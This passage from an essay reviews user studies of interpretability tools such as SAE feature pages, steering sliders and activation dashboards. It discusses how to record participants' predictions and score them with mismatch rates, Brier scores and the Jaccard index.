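Participants thought aloud while debugging two known faults in sessions of about 40 minutes. The first fault was that writing on a picture overrode what the picture showed. For example, one image of a banana initially got a 72% score for "zebra". The second was a gender bias, where replacing a man in a picture with a woman shifted CLIP's prediction towards lower-status jobs. In both tasks, participants began with the attributions alone. The experimenters switched on the sliders once participants had started to form hypotheses about the cause or had stopped making progress. At the end of each phase, the experimenters asked about understanding, confidence, trust and strategy.

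Seven of the eight participants recognised the writing as the problem in the first task, and all eight recognised the gender bias. All eight corrected both faults with the sliders. P7 fixed the first fault on the fourth attempt without recognising it or identifying the feature responsible. P2 recognised the fault but not the feature responsible, and got the right labels by turning up features related to bananas and cities. CLIP was presumably still responding to the writing, but the features P2 had turned up outweighed it, so the correction did not explain the error.

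Most participants (seven) turned down features that looked suspicious, and only two tried turning any up. Labarta and colleagues think the layout may have encouraged this, since SemanticLens lists the features that contributed most to the wrong prediction first.

### Did steering change how they reasoned?

Labarta and colleagues report that participants shifted from noticing associations to testing causes. In the attribution phase, all eight looked for connections between features and predictions. With the sliders, each completed at least one causal test, in which they formed a hypothesis, intervened and judged the result. Six stated a hypothesis before moving any slider.

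All eight participants intervened, but this is weaker evidence of causal reasoning than it seems, because nobody could intervene before the sliders appeared and it would have been odd not to afterwards. Six participants stated a hypothesis first, which is better evidence because P7 and P2 fixed the model without doing so.

Participants' reasons for trust also seemed to change. In the attribution phase, two participants expressed strong trust, citing how plausible the explanations were. After steering, six based their trust on how the model had responded. P4 made this shift, first saying that the explanations were consistent with the prediction and later praising the chance to verify a hypothesis. Three participants wanted more before they would trust the method, including P2, who asked for results on a full test set. Participants gave at least some of these reasons in answer to direct questions,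 not spontaneously during the task. People who have just used a slider to fix a model are also likely to mention the slider when asked why they trust the tool.

Five participants volunteered doubts about their causal conclusions. Labarta and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated reasoning. That seems right for P6, who wondered whether changing one feature also affected others, but less so for P5, who said of the slider and the output that "a correlation was definitely there". P5 had moved the slider and watched the prediction change, which is good evidence of cause and effect for that image. It didn't show whether the feature's description was accurate or whether the result would hold for other images.

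The fixed order creates two problems. Steering always came after attribution, so participants had more practice with the interface and the task by the time they got the sliders. Labarta and colleagues say they can't attribute the changes to steering alone. A comparison group that kept using attributions for the same extra time would help separate the effect of steering from that of practice. The gender task also always came second. Average attempts fell from 2.1 in the first task to 1.5 in the second, which the researchers attribute partly to learning and partly to the second task seeming easier. (The total line of their results table prints 1.3 for the second task, but the eight rows above it average 1.5, which is also the figure in the text.) Five people needed fewer attempts the second time, one needed the same number, and two needed more.

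Since every participant fixed every fault, the results also don't show who understood the model well and who understood it badly. The choice of faults probably caused this ceiling effect, because a fault like a word written across a banana is obvious from the image. P3 asked for a problem that they "genuinely could not figure out on their own", a fair criticism that the researchers accept. A group that saw the images and predictions without the tool would have shown how much of the diagnosis came from looking at the picture.

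The coding is another reason for caution. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, proposed initial codes from the transcripts and the research questions. The researchers checked these against the transcripts, merged or discarded some, and applied the final 22 themselves. They report no measure of agreement between coders. This hardly matters for the code "completed a causal test", but "evidence-based trust" takes more judgment, and two careful readers could easily disagree about whether it applies to one or two of the eight participants.

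### What the participants thought the slider did

The finding most relevant to mental models is among the additional results near the end of the paper. Only P8 understood that the slider multiplies a feature's activation. Four others thought it adjusted weights (the numbers a network learns in training), one thought of it as fine-tuning (training the model further), and one as some kind of contrastive change. The paper doesn't report what P1, the participant who had used steering before, thought.

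| Participant | Attempts to fix the writing fault | Attempts to fix the gender fault | Idea of the slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 1 | Not reported |
| P2 | 2 | 1 | Fine-tuning |
| P3 | 2 | 1 | Adjusting weights |
| P4 | 3 | 1 | Adjusting weights |
| P5 | 1 | 3 | Contrastive change |
| P6 | 3 | 1 | Adjusting weights |
| P7 | 4 | 2 | Adjusting weights |
| P8 | 1 | 2 | Multiplying an activation |

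P8 needed three attempts in total, the same as P2, who thought the slider fine-tuned the model. A person can therefore finish both tasks without correctly understanding the tool, so success at the tasks doesn't test that understanding. With only eight people and easy faults, though, this doesn't show that a correct understanding is useless.

Some of the participants' wrong ideas may be nearly right. A feature adds its activation times a fixed direction to CLIP's representation, and that direction consists of weights in the SAE. Doubling the activation has the same effect as doubling those weights, so a participant who called the slider a weight adjustment could have understood it accurately. The published categories don't distinguish that participant from one who wrongly believed that the tool had permanently altered CLIP's own weights.

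The differences matter most when a feature is inactive. If a user raises the slider for a stethoscope feature whose activation on a picture is zero, nothing happens, because the slider multiplies the activation. Someone who thinks the slider adds a concept to the image, as some other steering methods do, could wrongly conclude from this misunderstanding that CLIP ignores stethoscopes when it guesses people's jobs. The participants were unlikely to run into this, because a feature with zero activation also has zero attribution and so wouldn't appear among the top contributors. The tasks therefore gave them little reason to correct their ideas. Labarta and colleagues suggest explaining the slider with tooltips or animations, but haven't tested whether these would help.

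### What five PhD students wanted from SAEfarer

The SAEfarer pilot gave participants more freedom. Kerrigan and colleagues held a two-hour video call with each of five PhD students, who all did research related to interpretability or explainability and knew about SAEs. After a tutorial, the students answered practice questions on an example model, partly to check that they were reading the displays correctly. The paper doesn't report the results of these questions, though they were the closest thing in the pilot to a test of mental models. The students then had 30 minutes to explore the news classifier, with prompts such as which features go with its mistakes and whether any were surprising. Kerrigan and colleagues analysed the interviews that followed, so their findings are retrospective reports about the tool rather than a record of the students' thoughts while they used it.

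The students liked being able to rank features by the classifier's predictions and errors, though it wasn't obvious to them how to rank by error rate. Most wanted to see every feature that responds to a given piece of text, but SAEfarer displays one feature at a time. Students also commonly asked to read whole articles. Some had found features that went with many errors, and the snippets made the errors look reasonable. Without the full article, they couldn't tell whether the classifier was wrong or someone had mislabeled the article, and these explanations lead to very different beliefs about the network.

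Some students also had trouble reproducing a feature's behaviour in the test box. They doubted the quality of the SAE, partly for this reason and partly because some features had no clear meaning. One said the SAE's quality would limit the tool.

The students may have been right to doubt the SAE, and Kerrigan and colleagues list several ways to train a better one. But even with an excellent SAE, a snippet can give different activations without the rest of its article. The interviews can't show how much of the students' doubt was a sound judgment of the SAE and how much came from misunderstanding the test box. Pasting in the whole article would help to separate the two. If the original activation came back, the missing context caused the change.

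### What a usability score measures

Before the interview, the students filled in the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire in which people rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agree with ten statements about using a system. Half the statements are favourable, such as "the system is easy to use", and half are unfavourable. Each answer earns 0 to 4 points, with the unfavourable statements scored in reverse, and multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score out of 100. SAEfarer averaged 79, with individual scores of 90, 70, 80, 80 and 75.

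The statements are about whether the system felt complicated, consistent or quick to learn, so the score doesn't depend on the network. If someone had secretly replaced the SAE with a worse one that produced equally tidy pages, the students could have given the same scores and left with less accurate ideas about the classifier. One statement is about feeling confident while using the system, so even misplaced confidence raises the score. A low score would be more informative, because people who can't work the controls are unlikely to learn much about the network. A high score rules out that problem but doesn't show whether the user's mental model is accurate.

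ConceptViz is a tool for finding the SAE features that correspond to a concept. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) say in the abstract of *ConceptViz* that the tool helps researchers build "more accurate mental models" of features in language models, but their user study didn't measure the accuracy of participants' mental models. The 12 participants were undergraduate and master's students in computer science who had taken part in research on language models, and three had experience in explainability research. After 20 minutes of training, they spent 20 minutes looking for the one feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a concept they chose. Then they rated the tool's parts, workflow and usability, and were interviewed.

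Average ratings ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5. Of the 120 individual ratings, four were neutral and the rest were favourable. Li and colleagues don't report which features the participants picked for negative emotions, or whether those features were good choices. The statement that the steering view let participants observe a feature's causal impact on the output averaged 4.58, which reflects how strongly they felt that they had seen a causal effect. Labarta and colleagues similarly criticise the study for looking at the interface and not at how steering affects users' mental models and trust.

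ConceptViz can correct a mistaken idea about a feature, at least for an expert user. In one of the paper's demonstrations, an expert examined a feature with the machine-written description "references to plants and plant-related topics". ConceptViz plots how strongly each sample text activates a feature against how well the text fits the description. One sample activated the feature strongly but fit the description poorly, because it used "plant" to mean a factory. The expert concluded that the feature responds mainly to the word itself. Some of the students said they valued seeing this kind of mismatch, but the paper doesn't report how many changed their minds about a feature because of it.

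A few of the students' comments reveal something about their mental models. P3 liked being able to find the layer of the network most relevant to a concept. But ConceptViz finds that layer by comparing the user's query with descriptions of features that another language model wrote, so a layer can rank highly because its descriptions contain the right words. P9 said that lower layers detect concrete patterns and higher ones capture abstract concepts. This belief about the network is specific enough to test, but Li and colleagues quote it as advice on how to use the tool, and nobody asked P9 to predict which layer a given concept would appear in before seeing the answer.

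## Predictions recorded before the answer is shown

People who have seen an answer are bad at judging what they would have said without it. Asking the ConceptViz student to predict a concept's layer after the tool had displayed that layer would therefore not have tested the student's mental model.

### Why the order matters

Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, gave people accounts of historical and clinical cases and told some of them how a case had ended. People who were told an ending judged it more likely than people who weren't, even when it was unlikely or false. Knowing the ending also changed which details they considered relevant. They were largely unaware that the ending had influenced them, and they overestimated what they would have known without being told.

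The result for false endings is the most worrying one for interpretability, because a user who reads a wrong label on a feature page may feel she would have guessed it, just as she would with a correct label. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the bias as a form of overconfidence in which people underestimate how much they have to learn. A user who thinks she learned nothing new from the page has no reason to revise her mental model.

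The evidence for hindsight bias is mixed. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated one of the 1975 experiments with 890 people and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. They also repeated an experiment from Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, with 608 people and found a difference of 0.40. This experiment is closer to interpretability because it concerns the results of scientific experiments. But the replication record for the 1975 study also lists two failures, from 2024 and 2025. Even if the bias is weaker than its reputation suggests, writing down a prediction takes only a minute, and then no one has to reconstruct it from memory.

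Hindsight matters more because a tool's display can look plausible even when it is wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found "significant" brain activity because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper runs a similar test on the language model BERT with its weights set at random, so that it had learned nothing. For 300 sentences from film reviews, several components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations could predict this with some success. A standard correction would remove the correlations. The paper considers it a harder case when a result easily beats chance but doesn't beat the same analysis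 of a random network.

SAEs can produce such cases. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They scored the features by automated interpretability, in which a language model describes a feature from its strongest examples, and the same or another model uses the description to judge where the feature is active in other text. In many settings, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained models, although the gap was wider for small models.

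The judge was a language model, so this doesn't show that people would be fooled. Unlike the trained models' features, those from random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, and they didn't become more abstract in later layers. Heap and colleagues also point out that the descriptions may be true of the random network, which could be passing on patterns already in the text. Even then, a user who inferred that the random network had learned something would be wrong.

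A prediction should be specific enough that it would probably be false of a random network. "There is a feature that responds to apologies, including ones that don't contain the word *sorry*" is much better than "The tool will find interpretable features", since the tool would probably find some in a network that had learned nothing.

### What to write down

Participants should record a prediction, their confidence in it and their reason for it. The prediction has to be specific enough to be wrong, such as "this feature will fire on this text", where "fire" means that the feature's activation is above zero. The confidence should be a probability, since people mean different things by "fairly sure".

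A participant's written reason matters because a prediction can be right by accident. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a feature that helps distinguish text written by ChatGPT from text written by people. Given a random text of each kind, the feature ranks the pair correctly about 82% of the time. But it fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation, and in that dataset the machine-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. On this dataset, a participant who believed that the feature detects a machine's writing style would make the same good predictions as one who had noticed the full stops, so researchers could distinguish the two only by their written reasons. The first participant would predict badly on a dataset where all the texts end the same way.

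Because explaining one's thinking can change it, participants should commit to the prediction and probability before they write the reason. Writing the reason may still improve their next prediction, so researchers who want to measure people's unaided mental models could ask for reasons on only some items.

Yang, Battle and Hoffswell (2026), in *Dashboard Remixing*, provide a good model of the procedure, though they studied dashboards of business data rather than neural networks. Their software infers which analytical goals an existing dashboard's charts serve, regroups the charts under those goals and adds written summaries. To evaluate it, they interviewed six people with professional experience of dashboards. Each expert first looked at the original dashboard, stated its main goals and picked out one takeaway, thinking aloud throughout. The expert then saw the software's version and said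 where it matched their own reading, where it differed and what it included that they had missed. Finally, the experts described how they would improve the dashboard.

Yang and colleagues didn't tell the experts what the dashboards' creators had intended, both because they didn't have this information for public dashboards and because they argued it would have spoiled the experts' independent readings. The experts recorded those readings before seeing the summaries, which makes one expert's comment that the summaries included points "that I didn't think of" more believable.

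A study of mental models would need to add a few things to this procedure. The experts gave no probabilities, and the paper reports satisfaction ratings and comments but not how often the two readings matched. There was also no independent answer, so when an expert and the software disagreed about a dashboard's goals, nobody could say which was right. With a neural network, researchers can often check a prediction by running the input.

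### Three rates of mismatch

For each item in a study, let U be the user's prediction, T what the tool's display implies and N what the network does. For example, the user might predict whether a certain feature fires on a new text, and running the text through the network and the SAE gives N. If the user predicts whether a feature influences the classifier's label, N has to come from an intervention such as steering.

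The researchers count three kinds of mismatch and divide each count by the number of items:

- rate of U≠T: how often the user's prediction differs from what the display implies
- rate of T≠N: how often the display implies something false about the network
- rate of U=T≠N: how often the user and the display agree and are both wrong

What a mismatch between the user's prediction and the tool's display (U≠T) means depends on when she makes the prediction. Before she has seen the display, a mismatch means only that the display will contain something she didn't expect. Afterwards, it means that she has misread the display or doesn't believe it. A thorough study records both predictions. If she was right beforehand and then switched to the display's wrong answer, the display probably misled her. If she gave the same wrong answer both times, the error may come from what she already believed.

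Determining T also takes care. Six snippets about the Space Shuttle don't clearly imply anything about a text on the Huygens probe. Before the study starts, two people who have seen only the display could each answer every item independently. Where they disagree, the display doesn't clearly imply an answer, so it would be unfair to count the participant's answer as a mismatch.

These rates treat a wild guess and a firm belief alike. The Brier score takes confidence into account. If p is the probability that the participant gave to the feature firing, and o is 1 if it fired and 0 if it didn't, then over n items

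Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Another measure is surprise, in bits:

surprise = −log₂(q)

where q is the probability that the participant gave to what actually happened. An outcome that she considered certain has a surprise of 0 bits, one that she gave a probability of 0.5 has 1 bit, and one that she gave 0.25 has 2 bits.

For the last measure, the participant picks out the texts on which she expects the feature to fire. If E is that set and A is the set on which it does fire, the Jaccard index is

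J = (number of texts in both E and A) / (number of texts in E or A or both)

It is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have no text in common.

### A worked example

Suppose a feature page is labeled "medical emergencies", but a participant reads the page and decides that the feature is about the emergency services. For each of five new texts, she then gives a probability that the feature will fire. A probability above 0.5 counts as predicting that it fires.

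| Text | Her probability | U | T | N | Squared error | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An ambulance reaches a car crash | 0.9 | Fires | Fires | Fires | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 2. Paramedics hand a patient over to surgeons | 0.8 | Fires | Fires | Silent | 0.64 | 2.32 |
| 3. A fire crew clears an office building | 0.7 | Fires | Silent | Fires | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| 4. A guest has a seizure at dinner | 0.2 | Silent | Fires | Fires | 0.64 | 2.32 |
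| 5. A recipe for soup | 0.1 | Silent | Silent | Silent | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Average | | | | | 0.278 | 1.09 |

Her Brier score is 0.278 and her mean surprise is about 1.09 bits. Someone who answered 0.5 every time would have done better on both, with a Brier score of 0.25 and a surprise of 1 bit. She did worse despite being right about three of the five texts because she was confident in her two errors, and both measures penalize confident errors heavily.

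The user expected the feature to fire on texts 1, 2 and 3, and it fired on 1, 3 and 4. Two texts are in both sets and four are in at least one, so the Jaccard index is 0.5. Her predictions differed from the tool's (U≠T) on 2 of the 5 texts (3 and 4), and the tool's differed from the network's behavior (T≠N) on 2 of the 5 (2 and 3). She and the tool made the same wrong prediction (U=T≠N) on 1 of the 5 (text 2).

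On text 3 she disagreed with the label and was right, so U≠T isn't simply an error rate. A test of whether she had understood the display would have counted her answer as wrong. On text 4 she also disagreed with the label, but the label was right. On text 2 she and the label were both wrong, though her written reason suggests that she didn't get the error from the label. She expected the feature to fire because of the paramedics, not because of the medical emergency. The rate of U=T≠N still includes this item.

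Five texts are far too few to judge her, because a single text can determine whether she seems to understand the feature or seems to predict worse than chance. If the feature had not activated on the seizure text, her Brier score would have been 0.158 and her mean surprise 0.69 bits, both well ahead of always answering 0.5.

The measures also have problems that adding more texts wouldn't fix. The rate of T≠N depends on which texts the researchers choose, and it can fall to zero if the texts are easy. The Brier score can be misleadingly good when a feature is rare. If a feature fires on 1% of texts, someone who knows only this and always answers 0.01 will score about 0.01, where 0 is perfect. Researchers should compare participants' scores with the score from that strategy, or choose texts so that the feature fires on about half of them.

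Surprise becomes infinite if a participant gives a probability of 0 to something that then happens. A study can prevent this by limiting answers to between 0.01 and 0.99, but one answer at the limit can still score 6.6 bits and dominate the average. Surprise calculated this way also doesn't measure how surprised anyone felt. The Jaccard index doesn't include confidence or the texts that the participant correctly left out. It also can't distinguish someone who expects too much from someone who expects too little. The index is 0.5 if she names ten texts and the feature fires on only five of them, or if she names five and the feature fires on those and five more.

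### Features that stay silent when they should fire

Even someone who reads a feature page perfectly will make some wrong predictions. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often a feature fires on new texts that resemble its examples, a rate they call the feature's sensitivity. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 texts on which it fires and asked for ten more like them. They didn't supply a description of the feature because a bad description could itself have caused failures.

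They began with 10,000 features from an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and could test 2,061 of them. Most did well, but of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on automated interpretability, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on no more than a fifth. The pages for these features would show consistent examples and a description that passes an automatic check. For the worst 23, a participant who studied the page and predicted that the feature would fire on a similar text would usually be wrong, even though she had read the page correctly. Every such item is therefore a case of T≠N and, once she has made her prediction, of U=T≠N.

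One objection is that the language model may have written texts that didn't match. To check, Tian and colleagues showed human annotators a feature's examples along with one more text, without revealing its source. It could be a genuine example, a text written for another feature, or a text that had failed to activate the feature. The annotators judged 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the genuine ones, and only one of the 62 failed texts "unrelated". At least one annotator was also an author, but the blinding makes this less of a concern.

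The features they tested may not be typical. They left out rare features and features that often failed to fire when their own examples were cut to about ten tokens on either side of the activating token. They say that many features failed in this way, which makes it more plausible that missing context caused the trouble SAEfarer's users had with the test box.

Larger SAEs had lower sensitivity. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 with about a million. With the larger SAEs, a careful reader who always expects a feature to fire on a matching text will be wrong about one time in seven. Researchers who ask for such predictions should measure sensitivity first, so that they don't blame participants for unavoidable errors.

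When a feature does not fire on a relevant text, the network may still have represented that text through another feature. In a known problem called feature absorption, a general feature such as "math" does not fire when a more specific one such as "algebra" does. This is still a serious problem for an auditor. If she relies on one feature to detect harmful requests and it has low sensitivity, she will miss some of them, however good the feature's examples look.

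There is no evidence yet on how people handle such features. Researchers could test this by showing participants some of the 82 pages mixed with better ones and recording the probabilities they give before seeing each result. If participants were equally confident about both kinds, this would suggest that they can't tell from a page when to be less confident.

### Eighty people predict a chatbot's personality

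*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) recorded participants' predictions before showing them a display based on a model's activations. The participants were 80 American adults recruited online, not interpretability researchers, and they were asked to design a chatbot that gives emotional support. Each wrote a system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts, and then rated how strongly the prompt would bring out each of eight traits, on a scale from 0 to 10 between two opposites such as sycophantic and honest.

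The tool compares the prompt with a direction in the model's activations for each trait. To find the direction for empathy, the researchers had the model answer questions under instructions to be empathetic and under instructions to be cold. The average activations for the empathetic answers, minus those for the cold ones, give a direction b. If a is the list of activations at the last token of the participant's prompt, the persona score is

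s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

which measures how far the activations lie along that direction. The researchers rescaled the scores so that 1 was the highest they had obtained from prompts written to express the trait as strongly as possible. Half of the participants or slightly more (42) saw the scores in a circular chart before chatting with their bot for ten minutes. The others saw only definitions of the traits.

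Karny and colleagues analyzed the two ends of each trait separately, which gave 16 scores. They dropped toxicity because no prompt activated it. On average, participants misjudged 11 of the remaining 15. They overestimated how empathetic, encouraging, factual, honest, funny and casual their bots would be, and underestimated how sycophantic, formal and, above all, serious they would be. Karny and colleagues call this an optimism bias, which fits most of the results, but participants also slightly underestimated how respectful the bots would be and overestimated how antisocial they would be.

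The figure of 11 out of 15 counts traits for which the average prediction differed from the average score, so it isn't a rate of U≠T as defined above. A trait could pass as accurate even if half the participants guessed far too high and half far too low. The 15 traits also come from only eight questions, so expecting a bot to be funnier than its score and expecting it to be less serious count as two mistakes, though they are much the same. Participants still had a good idea of which prompts would score higher, and were wrong mainly about how high the scores would be. Their predictions correlated positively with the scores for all 15 traits, and for empathy the correlation was 0.68.

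Part of that error may come from the scale. Nobody had told the participants that the top score meant matching the most extreme prompts the researchers could generate. The researchers also found that shorter prompts got stronger scores for the same content, so a participant who wrote a long prompt could seem to have overestimated her bot's traits. Prompt length can't explain the traits that participants underestimated. The researchers suggest that converting coarse ratings into scores may also have made the predictions look too extreme.

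A bigger limitation is that the "actual" values are the tool's own scores. The study therefore compares U with T, not with the chatbot's behaviour, N. To check the scores, the researchers had another language model write prompts that expressed each trait at five levels. The intended level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in five of the eight scores, but only about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination. This check didn't cover conversations, so when a participant expected an honest bot and the chart showed otherwise, the participant may have been right. The chart seems to have been right in one case, where a participant who had asked for truth and honesty saw that the chart gave them little weight and then received false information from the bot.

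Participants liked the chart, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. After the chat, those who had seen the chart trusted their bot more, with an average of 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 in the other group (p = 0.042). This is thin evidence for the paper's conclusion that the display raised trust, because the group with the chart had started out slightly more trusting and the change in trust didn't differ detectably between the groups. The comparison after the chat was also the only one of ten such comparisons to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, which could easily happen by chance.

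The chart had no detectable effect on what people did. With or without it, they wrote about 1.6 different prompts each and ended up with similar bots. If the chart raised trust, it did so without noticeably changing their designs, which should worry anyone who hopes such displays will make people more careful. However, the chart may have had little opportunity to affect behavior in ten minutes on an easy task.

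The study can't show whether the chart improved anyone's mental model, because participants never predicted the traits of a second prompt after seeing the scores for their first. That would have been the natural test and needed only one more page of ratings. Participants did rate how well they thought they could predict unintended behaviour, but the chart made no difference to those ratings.

### An earlier dashboard, without recorded predictions

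In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) had already shown information from a chatbot's activations to people outside interpretability research. Their dashboard displays what the model has inferred about its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and updates during the conversation. It reads these inferences from the activations with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on conversations with a known kind of user. Users can also correct an inference and have the chatbot answer again. Nineteen people tried it while asking for advice on clothes, travel and exercise. Most were students or researchers, and all had used chatbots before.

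After six turns of conversation, the dashboard's values for age, gender and education matched what participants had reported about themselves 78% of the time. This figure measures how accurately the chatbot inferred users' traits, not how faithfully the dashboard displayed those inferences. One man saw that the dashboard listed him as female while the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, so the dashboard was apparently displaying the chatbot's inference correctly even though the inference was wrong.

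Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the dashboard described them correctly. They were unusually well placed to judge this because they knew their own age. But software that guessed age from the messages alone, without reading the activations, could pass the same check. Changing the activations gives better evidence for the dashboard. In tests on 30 questions per attribute, shifting the chatbot's representation of the user along the probes' directions changed its answers in the expected way at least 80% of the time, as judged by another language model. A second set of probes, which the researchers trained to control the chatbot, reached at least 93%.

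Eight participants said they were surprised that the chatbot had such a model of them, or that it was so accurate. Nobody had asked participants beforehand what they expected, so we can't tell how many of the other eleven had expected it and how many only felt afterwards that they had.

Participants enjoyed using the controls to change their supposed gender or income and see how the chatbot's answers differed. Chen and colleagues could easily have asked them to write down a prediction before seeing each new answer. One participant had requested a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives, and when he set his socioeconomic status towards low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Chen and colleagues say they hadn't expected this kind of bias, but they have no record of whether the participant expected it.

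## Controlled experiments that compare tools

Recorded predictions show how accurate someone's mental model of a network is, but not whether a tool improved it. A person who predicts well after reading a feature page might have predicted just as well without it. To find out whether the tool helped, researchers need to compare people who used it with similar people who used something else or nothing.

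### Who gets the tool, and what the others get

If participants choose their own tools, the more experienced ones may prefer the more technical tool and then score better because of their experience. Random assignment prevents experience from influencing who uses which tool. The groups can still differ in experience by chance, but the margin of error around the result, which is wide for small groups, accounts for this.

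Researchers can also have every participant use every tool. This requires fewer people because it compares each person's results across tools, but what participants learn from the first tool carries over to the second. Researchers should therefore randomize the order of the tools, but in Labarta and colleagues' study, steering always came second.

The control condition is what the comparison group receives. One option is no tool at all, which shows how well people do using general knowledge and hints in the test itself, often better than blind guessing. This control is easy to beat, because almost any relevant information helps. A more demanding control is a simple alternative that is easy to produce. If a page with a label, a histogram and a steering control leads to no better predictions than six snippets of text, its extra parts haven't helped users predict and may have slowed them down.

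### Predicting what a model will output

Early experiments concerned a model's outputs rather than its activations. A model is simulatable to the extent that a person can predict its outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020) measured simulatability in two ways in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In forward simulation, people see a new input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output for it, then predict the output for a changed version of that input.

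Some earlier tests were too easy because they showed people an explanation of the prediction they had to guess. For example, the popular method LIME, which approximates the model's behaviour around a single input with a weighted sum, displays the predicted output. Hase and Bansal therefore showed people explanations of the model's predictions on one set of inputs and tested them on another. They also chose inputs on which the model was right only half the time. Otherwise, participants could have scored well by working out the correct answer and assuming the model would give it too.

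The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They gave 2,166 answers about two kinds of model, one that judged whether film reviews were positive and one that used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Each participant saw one of five kinds of explanation, and ten took a second test with a different kind of explanation and the other dataset. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples of the model's predictions and then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

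Before seeing any explanations, participants answered correctly about 63% of the time on the reviews and 71% on the census data. Only two improvements stood out. LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11 percentage points (95% interval about 2 to 20), and a method that compares each input with a typical example raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points (about 1 to 18). Neither result is secure, because the paper reports 20 such comparisons, and about one would pass the usual threshold by luck even if no explanation helped.

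Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in participants' accuracy to the explanations, but no group took the test a second time without them. By the second attempt, participants had already seen the questions, and in the forward test they had studied the examples twice. Practice probably didn't help much, since accuracy barely changed with several of the explanation methods.

An explanation can be accurate and still not help people predict what a model will do. In one test item, the model had rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The altered version began "A teary film", with two other words changed, and the model rated it negative. One method explained the original prediction by the presence of the word "bittersweet". That explanation doesn't cover a sentence without the word, so a participant who understood it would still have had to guess.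 After people had seen explanations of various kinds, only 7 of 13 answers to this item were right.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". A display that combined four methods averaged 5.1 on the census data but raised accuracy there by only 0.3 points. Across the counterfactual tests, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who rated an explanation more highly were more likely to predict correctly. For the film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 points in the chance of a correct answer. Any relationship is therefore too weak for designers to use ratings in place of a test.

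Other simulatability experiments have had mixed results. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reviews one that found that highlighting parts of a picture didn't help people predict a model's answers to questions about the picture. It also reviews one that found some kinds of explanation useful when people had to predict the output from the explanation alone. The second finding is hard to compare with Hase and Bansal's, because an explanation that reveals the answer would do very well on such a test.

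### Which image activates this unit?

To test whether people understand what happens inside a network, researchers had to ask about something other than its output. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people about individual units of GoogLeNet, an image classifier that interpretability researchers had already studied closely.

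The experiments tested feature visualization, which produces a synthetic image for a unit in a neural network. A program starts with random noise and changes the pixels step by step to maximize the unit's activation. The method's supporters expected this image to reveal more than a photograph could. If a photograph of a dog strongly activates a unit, the cause might be the eyes, the fur or the whole face, whereas a synthetic image should contain only what the unit responds to.

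Participants saw either one or nine images that activated a unit strongly and, in some versions, the same number that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. These two came from opposite extremes of the unit's range, which made the task as easy as possible. The example images were either synthetic images or real photographs. The researchers had included these photographs only as a baseline, but the photographs explained the units better than the synthetic images did. In the first experiment, participants were right 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. They were also more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster.

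The comparison may seem unfair to the synthetic images, since the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how a network treats real inputs, and that supporters of synthetic images had claimed they would reveal this more precisely. This is a good reply as far as prediction is concerned, but synthetic images may still be useful for something else, such as separating a dog's eye from the rest of its face.

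In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part. Participants chose the copy that would still activate the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups, four that saw different kinds of reference image and one that saw none, and analysed 50 people's results from each group.

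| Experiment | Participants | No reference images | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, first experiment | 10 | Close to 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Two photographs, second experiment | 23 | Not reported | 72% | 91% |
| Two covered copies | 50 per condition | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

The last row shows why an experiment needs both controls. People who saw synthetic images scored 67%, but people who saw no reference images scored 60%, perhaps because they assumed that covering the main object would matter most. The synthetic images therefore added about 7 points, rather than the 17 suggested by a comparison with guessing, which would give 50%. Ordinary photographs produced nearly the same gain. Blurring everything in the photographs except the most important patch didn't noticeably improve scores.

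### Are larger models easier to understand?

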